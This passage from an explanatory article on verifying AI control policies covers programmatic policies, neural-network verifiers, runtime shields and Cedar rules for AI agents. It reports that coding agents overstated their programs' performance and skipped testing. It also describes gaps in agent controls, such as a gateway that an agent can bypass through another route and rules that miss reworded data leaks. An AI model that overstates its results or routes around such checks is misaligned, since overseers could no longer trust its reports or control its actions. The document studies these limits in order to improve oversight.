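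The simplified Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. To prove that the tree never loses, the researchers tried to show that a ball starting in the upper half always comes back up within 40 steps. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Adding one question to the tree fixed the problem, as did making the paddle slightly longer, and with either change the proof succeeded in under five seconds. The original network handled this case correctly, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed in others.

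The researchers had no model of how Atari Pong works, so they couldn't prove that the larger tree never loses. They could prove only that its action stays the same under small changes to its inputs, which took under three seconds per state. A leading tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the same five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The tree also received positions and speeds as numbers, which is easier than working them out from the screen.

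A person may not be able to follow a tree with hundreds of nodes, even though a solver can handle it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that nobody could work through a deep tree themselves.

### Programs that drive a racing car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) looked for programs that resemble what an engineer would write. Programs in their language can read a sensor's current or past values, do arithmetic, choose between cases and add up recent readings. In the car-racing experiments, each sum covered only the last five readings, so no program could loop forever.

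The researchers also supplied an outline, called a sketch, of a program that switches between standard controllers. Such a controller calculates its correction from the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error. The search had to find the switching conditions and all the numbers. It tried program structures similar to the current one, shorter ones first, and tuned their numbers to imitate a trained network. It then drove the car with the best program, computed what the network would have done in the situations that arose, and searched again, repeating this until the reward stopped improving. Without the sketch, it found no program that could finish a lap within the 12-hour limit.

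The finished program was 13% slower per lap than the network on an easy track and 45% slower on a harder one. The researchers proved that the program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 if the engine-speed readings have barely changed. They also proved upper and lower limits on its commands, but these were of little use because the simulator already enforces its own limits. Neither result shows that the car stays on the road. Proving that would require a model of the car and the track.

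The program also seemed to generalise better, since it finished laps on four tracks it had never seen, while the network crashed on all of them. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that this was because the program drove more slowly. They retrained networks with a reward that put half as much weight on speed. Only 17 of 45 networks learned to finish their training track, but between 69% and 100% of those also finished each new one. Training was therefore unreliable, but the successful networks show that the program's advantage did not come from being a program. Rajabpour and colleagues think programs may have a real advantage on tasks that need an organised memory, such as a stack. For ordinary control tasks, the main reason to prefer a program is that people can check it.

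### Language models as policy writers

VIPER and Verma's search could find only programs of a form that the researchers had chosen in advance. Language models can write almost any kind of program and revise it based on its performance. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) reports that programs produced this way performed about as well as networks trained with PPO on two standard control tasks.

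Some programs now score slightly higher than a language model that chooses each action itself. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Python policies averaged 0.870 on 16 one-player text games, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The programs scored higher on only three games and lower on five, so the two were nearly equal overall. But running the programs cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. The researchers considered a complete policy much harder to write for a two-player game.

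Six months later, coding agents had managed that for two complicated games. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave each agent a description of a game, a way to play it and an empty file. The finished program had to play without calling a language model. Programs by GPT-6 Astra won 33 of 48 games against StarCraft II's hardest built-in opponent, which cheats, and all 48 games of Civilization at the hardest setting tested. Claude Fable 5, from the previous generation, had won no games against that StarCraft opponent. But built-in opponents are a weaker test than the best neural networks. DeepMind's AlphaStar network ranked above 99.8% of human StarCraft II players in 2019.

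The agents were poor judges of their own programs. In 65 of 91 sessions on a smaller game, they never tested the final program on a new starting position. Of the 21 claims agents made about how well their program would do, 18 were too high. Anyone relying on such a program therefore needs independent tests or a proof.

In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues had a language model write Python controllers for a simulated steel mill, which presses a hot slab thinner in several passes. For each pass, the controller chooses how much to press, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The model wrote 174 controllers, and an audit done mostly with a solver proved key safety properties for every one. The best controller scored 35% higher than a simple hand-written one on the scenarios used to search for controllers.

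Under unfamiliar conditions, however, the best controller stalled and never finished the slab. The safety properties didn't require progress, so a controller could stall and still pass the audit. In tests under more familiar conditions, this controller also exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four for the hand-written one. The proofs covered a controller's commands but not the resulting forces. Both problems came from the specification. Siboni and colleagues did not compare their controllers with neural networks.

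Most of these programs are in ordinary Python. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews earlier systems, including one that used a language model to guide its search, and describes that system's restricted language as a core weakness. A steel-mill controller that does some arithmetic and compares a few numbers should still be easy to write in a total language.

### Tegmark's conjecture

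If networks can write what they have learned as programs, people might not need to deploy the networks at all. In his short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes using powerful networks to discover algorithms and then having them write those algorithms as verified software. The proposal develops an idea from his earlier work with Steve Omohundro. Tegmark observes that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of their knowledge into code. He conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence.

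One way to extract knowledge from a network is to analyze its internal workings. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues did this automatically for small networks trained on simple tasks with numbers and lists. Their method translated a network's internal states into whole numbers, worked out how each input changes them, and searched for a short formula that describes the changes. It produced correct Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4, which wrote programs without looking inside the networks, solved 30. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on one.

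The other way is to ask the model to write the program. Newer models are clearly better at this. In Huang and Xiao's smaller game, programs by Claude Opus 4.8 won 39% of games, those by Claude Fable 5 won 85% and those by GPT-6 Astra won 98%. This fits the conjecture but doesn't confirm it. Tegmark's claim is about the fraction of its knowledge that a model can write down, and a more intelligent model also knows more that it might be unable to write down. Much of what the programs contain also came from experiments with the game, not from what the model already knew. When models had to write the program in one attempt without playing, even the best averaged no more than 27%.

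*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) comes closer to a test, because it compares a model that plays visual games directly with a program that the same model writes. The programs made more progress on average, but they also had an advantage unrelated to knowledge, since the model could think at length between attempts when writing a program and had to act quickly when playing. A better test would give several generations of models the same wide range of tasks and unlimited time, and measure how much of each model's own performance its programs reproduce.

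Greater intelligence may not enable a network to write its policy as a checkable program. People are far more intelligent than cats, but they still can't write down how they recognise a friend's face. If some skills consist of millions of small associations with no shorter description, a more intelligent network could list them all, but the list would be as hard to check as the network itself.

Juliano (2019) foresaw this problem in *Towards Transparent Machine Learning*, which proposes that learning systems should produce source code from the start, possibly in a total language. Juliano warns that a total program, such as Ackermann's function, can still run for an impractically long time. Juliano worries more about legibility, calling incomprehensible source code "just another type of opaque model", and expects the first such programs to consist of functions with random-looking names and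 up to nine unlabelled inputs.

### Tasks with and without a readable program

Programs have matched neural networks mainly where a few meaningful numbers describe the situation. A program with three nodes can balance a pole, and programs can manage Pong if a separate component locates the ball. They have done somewhat worse than networks in racing and simulated running, where small continuous adjustments affect the score. Programs are strong at StarCraft II and Civilization, but nobody knows how they would do against the best networks, and nobody has proved anything important about how they play.

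No readable program matches a network at recognising everyday objects in photographs, transcribing speech or holding an open conversation. Programmers spent decades writing rules for these tasks before networks outperformed those rules. The programs in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* locate objects on a game screen, but a game's graphics vary much less than views of a street.

An engineer can combine the two by letting a network interpret the camera image and a checked program choose the action. The proof about the program then assumes that the network's description is right. If the network reads the tank's level as 5 when it is 9, the checked program keeps the valve shut, and an inflow of 2 makes the tank overflow.

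## What can be checked if the policy stays a neural network?

One pass through a neural network is already a total function, so there is no need to prove that it returns an output. The hard part is stating a useful property of the outputs and proving that it holds for every input.

Language models add a loop, in which the model produces one token, appends it to the text and runs again until it produces a marker that ends the answer. It may never produce that marker, so developers set a maximum length, which is a form of fuel. The loop then always ends, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every possible text. A practical proof therefore needs a compact description of the texts it covers.

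### Bounds for a network with two neurons

A very small network can control the tank's valve. Each of its two neurons does some arithmetic on the level and returns the result, or 0 if the result is negative:

```text
a     = max(0, level − 5)
b     = max(0, level − 6)
score = a − b − 0.5
```

The valve opens when the score is above 0. At level 5 or below, both neurons return 0 and the score is −0.5. At level 6 or above, the score is 0.5, so the network matches the policy from the Lean example.

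Nobody can read a large network this way, so a verifier calculates limits on its output instead. Suppose we want to prove that the valve opens at every level from 6 to 10. The simplest method calculates a range of values for each neuron. Here `a` lies between 1 and 5 and `b` between 0 and 4, so the lowest possible score appears to be 1 − 4 − 0.5 = −3.5, and the proof fails. The method combines the value of `a` at level 6 with the value of `b` at level 10, although the tank can't be at both levels at once.

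A method called CROWN avoids this by expressing its limits as formulas in the original input. From level 6 upwards, `a` is the level minus 5 and `b` is the level minus 6, so the level cancels out and the score is exactly 0.5. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a similar example in which simple ranges are twice as wide as they should be and CROWN's are exact.

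CROWN loses precision where a neuron switches between 0 and a positive value, because it replaces the bend with straight lines above and below. For levels from 0 to 10, the best such lines give an upper bound of 2.5 on the score, while the true maximum is 0.5. The verifier can split the problem at level 5. Below 5, both neurons return 0. Above 5, `a` equals the level minus 5 and `b` is at least the level minus 6, so the score is at most 0.5.

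Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Good limits let a verifier rule out most cases without splitting them, and graphics processors can work on thousands of the remaining cases at once.

### From ACAS Xu to networks with 138 million parameters

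The standard test for these methods comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The test uses 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "turn hard left". One property requires that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "no turn needed" stays below a fixed limit.

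Guy Katz and colleagues first checked ten such properties in 2017. Some queries took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, each a specific encounter in which a network breaks the rule. The checks are now routine enough to be one step of a MathWorks product tutorial, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

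The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Its results varied widely between tests:

| Test | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, for classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, for classifying photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
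| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they multiply computed values, and the products are hard to enclose between straight lines. The organisers of that test had also removed the queries that a basic method could prove.

The image queries mostly concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to one photograph don't change the network's answer. A proof of local robustness covers every version of that photograph with changes that small, but no other photograph. Special training makes more of these proofs succeed but lowers the network's accuracy. One network classified 84% of a set of small photographs correctly, and for 66% of the set a verifier could prove that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 255. For a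 network trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures were 57% and 35%.

Verifiers also give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had Claude Code write it in two months. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, but that test can hardly expose a false proof because its designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tests. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

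Rounding can also make a network violate a property that was verified by only a tiny margin, because most verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the computer running it rounds each result. The organisers therefore treat a counterexample separately if it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

For language models, the proofs so far cover only parts of old, small systems. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives limits for the attention calculations in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) analyses GPT-2 one layer at a time because verifiers don't yet scale to the whole model. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin nearly halved the memory needed per processor by splitting the calculation between two, but for deeper networks the limits became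 far too loose to be useful. A second method saved 34–39% of the memory and kept the limits identical.

Better verifiers wouldn't help where the network doesn't have the property being checked. For example, Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, so no sound verifier could prove those predictions robust to synonyms.

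### A car in a crosswind

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) shows how to connect a proof about a network with a proof about the physical system it controls. The example is a car on a straight road whose edges are 3 units from its centre line. At each step, the crosswind changes by at most 1 and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network reads the current and previous sensor values and corrects the car's sideways speed. The theorem is that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

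Without a correction or a change in the wind, the car would repeat its last sideways movement. Its next position would be twice the current position minus the previous one. The ideal correction is the negative of that number, which returns the car to the centre line. The network only has to come close to it:

```text
if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, then
| correction + 2 × current reading − previous reading | < 1.25
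```

The possible errors then add up to less than 3. The two sensor readings contribute at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, the wind at most 1, and the network less than 1.25. A car that has been on the road for two steps is therefore still on it at the next step and, by the invariant, at every later step.

A neural network verifier proves that the network, which has only two inputs, meets the condition. A proof assistant separately proves that any function that meets the condition keeps the car on the road. Daggitt and colleagues did this in Rocq, Isabelle, Agda and the industrial proof assistant Imandra. In Rocq they also proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely, modelling the device with differential equations. Tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a limited period.

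### The Vehicle language and the embedding gap

People write safety requirements in metres, but a network usually receives rescaled numbers. Suppose the designers convert positions from −4 to 4 metres into inputs from 0 to 1. The limit of 3.25 metres then becomes about 0.91. If an engineer converts it wrongly, the verifier may prove a true statement about the wrong positions on the road. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this mismatch between the problem and the network's vectors the embedding gap.

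Vehicle, the small functional language that Daggitt and colleagues use, is meant to close this gap. In the example from *Vehicle* (2024), the engineer writes the requirement in metres, together with the function that rescales the inputs. The compiler then translates this one specification into a training objective for the network, queries for a verifier, and definitions for a proof assistant, so nobody has to keep three versions consistent by hand.

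Vehicle can't help when nobody can write the conversion. No known formula describes every camera image in which a pedestrian is two metres away. One of the tests in VNN-COMP instead uses a second network to generate road images from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. A verifier can then check whether the first network's distance estimate is right for every image the generator can produce. The winning tool proved 8 of the 21 queries and refuted 12. Even a complete proof would cover only the images the generator can produce, and a real camera might produce others.

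### Putting the network inside Lean

With Vehicle, the proof assistant relies on the verifier's result, so the verifier must be trusted too. *TorchLean* (2026) removes much of this dependence by defining networks in Lean itself. Lean can compute interval and CROWN-style bounds for them. If these are too loose, an outside solver can look for tighter ones and produce a certificate that Lean checks. People run and verify the same definition, so no conversion between formats can introduce an error.

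Daggitt (2026) warns in a talk that merely writing a network down may crash a proof assistant, since even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. PyTorch, the most common software for building networks, also has more than 3,500 types of operation, each of which would need a formal definition. For now, engineers can check a tiny controller with a small trusted base, but to check a large image classifier they have to trust a verifier that may contain bugs.

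### Learned certificates

The proof about the car depended on a person finding the right condition. For more complicated motion, researchers can train another network to serve as the certificate.

One kind of certificate shows that a system reaches its goal. For the tank, the water level can serve as this certificate. At level 6 or above the valve is open, so at most 2 units flow in while 3 flow out, and the level falls by at least 1 per step. A tank at level 10 therefore reaches 5 or below within five steps. A decreasing measure shows that a recursive function terminates by the same argument.

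A safety certificate is a function whose value is at most 0 at the start and above 0 in every unsafe state. If the value is at most 0 before a step, it must also be at most 0 after the step. For the tank, "level minus 7" works.

Such a function is hard to guess for a drone, so researchers train a network to satisfy the conditions at many sample states and then have a verifier search for a state that violates them. They can add any state it finds to the training data.

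VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. Another test had 80 queries about a controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The two best tools proved 68 of them and refuted the other 12, while no other tool settled more than nine.

All these networks are small, with 275 to about 4,000 parameters. A certificate has to hold for every state in a region, which is much harder to check than small changes to one photograph. The designers also modeled the drone's physics with a neural network trained to imitate the real equations, so the proof doesn't cover the difference between that model and a real drone.

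### Shields from a proved model

If nobody can prove enough about the network, engineers can put a checked component, called a shield, between it and the machine to block or replace unsafe actions while the system runs. ARIA's "gatekeeper" is a more ambitious version of this idea.

In 2018 Nathan Fulton and André Platzer showed how to derive a shield for a learning system from a safety proof in KeYmaera X. The proof about the tank's hybrid program covers every controller that shuts the valve only at level 8 or below. The ModelPlex tool turns such a proof into a condition that a computer can evaluate immediately. For the tank, the condition is "the valve is open or the level is at most 8". If the network tries to shut the valve at level 9, the shield keeps it open.

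*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that Fulton and Platzer use a second monitor to detect when the model is wrong. In the model, the level rises by at most 2 per unit of time when the valve is shut. If it jumps from 5 to 9 in one unit, the real inflow is greater than the model allows, and the monitor reports this. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes such a check as finishing the proof at run time. The proof shows that every motion in the model is safe, and the monitor uses measurements to check whether the latest motion was one of them. The report may still come too late, because no policy can cope with a steady inflow of 4.

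A shield must allow for the worst case in its model, so it also blocks actions that would have been harmless. Suppose a car can only accelerate at 2 metres per second squared or brake at 5, and its policy chooses between them once per second. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If it accelerates for one second, it covers 11 metres, reaches 12 metres per second and needs another 14.4 metres to stop. The shield must therefore forbid acceleration whenever an obstacle is less than 25.4 metres away. If the policy chooses ten times per second, that distance drops to 11.4 metres. Slow decisions or a cautious model can therefore account for many of the harmless actions that a shield blocks.

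Engineers can add the shield only after training, or use it during training as well. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), early feedback from the monitors made learning significantly faster. Training with the shield may also help the policy work within the shield's restrictions, since a policy shielded only after training may end up in situations that training did not cover. But a policy always trained with a shield may never learn to avoid the danger without one.

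The same overview describes a way to handle uncertainty about the model. The shield allows only actions that are safe under every plausible model and discards a model when its predictions turn out wrong. This makes the system very cautious at first and less so as evidence accumulates.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes how to avoid blocking altogether. A verifier searches in advance for a state in the safe region where the network would choose an action the condition forbids. If there is none, the network can drive without a shield. This combines a proof about the world with a proof about the network, as in the crosswind example. Nobody has to extract a readable program from the network first, but the network's inputs must be meaningful numbers, such as distance and speed.

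### Cedar rules for AI agents

An AI agent that answers customers' emails has no equations of motion, but it acts on the world mainly by calling software tools. Amazon's language Cedar can limit those calls. Its original purpose was authorisation, which means deciding who may do what in a computer system. This rule, in simplified form, lets an agent give small refunds:

```cedar
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
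when { principal.role == "refund-agent" && context.amount < 100 };
```

Cedar refuses every request unless a `permit` rule allows it, and any matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that Cedar's rules have no loops and can't open files or use the network. The rules therefore always finish quickly, and a company can safely run even those written by people it doesn't trust.

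These restrictions also let a machine compare whole sets of rules. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a translation into logic for which an automatic solver can always find the answer. To compare an old and a new version, the solver searches for a request that one allows and the other refuses. If someone had changed `< 100` to `<= 100`, it would find a refund of exactly 100. No method can always find the answer for rules written in Python. *Cedar* (2024) reports that Amazon's developers modelled the language in Lean and proved important properties of its design, and that customers run a version written in Rust.

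If a rule causes an error, for example because a request lacks an amount, Cedar ignores that rule. This is safe for a `permit` rule, but ignoring a `forbid` rule can let through a request that the rule should have stopped. Cedar's validator helps people find such mistakes before they use the rules.

Since March 2026, Amazon has offered Cedar as a standard way to control agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that a gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against rules kept separate from the agent's code. AWS describes the gateway as a checkpoint that the language model can't get around, but it checks only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the same database is not restricted. People can also write rules in ordinary English and have software convert them to Cedar, though, as with translations into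 Lean, someone still has to check that the result matches what the writer meant.

### Which harms can a rule describe?

A Cedar rule can use only the request and the data that the application supplies with it. This makes some instructions easy to enforce and others impossible:

| Instruction to the agent | Can a rule enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Never refund 100 or more at once | Yes |
| Never refund more than 1,000 in a day | Only if the application keeps a running total and supplies it |
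| Never send customer data outside the company | Partly: a rule can limit the recipients, but it can't recognise data that the agent has reworded |
| Never mislead a customer | No |
| Never write code with a hidden flaw | No |

The daily limit is easy to overlook, but without it an agent could make 100 refunds of 99 each, all allowed by the rule above, and pay out 9,900.

Shields and proofs about networks are both limited to properties that can be written as formulas. "The level is at most 10" is one such property, and a sensor can measure the level. Nobody has written a formula that separates honest text from misleading text, so a verifier would have no honesty property to prove even if it could handle the largest language models. Someone could train another network to classify the text, but a proof that the agent satisfies the classifier would show that the text is honest only if the classifier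 is right.

How much a rule achieves also depends on the agent's tools. If an agent has a tool that runs any program, Cedar can allow or forbid its use, but no rule can determine in general what a program will do. If the agent instead has separate tools for looking up an order and issuing a refund, a few short rules can cover everything it does through them, although the agent can do less.
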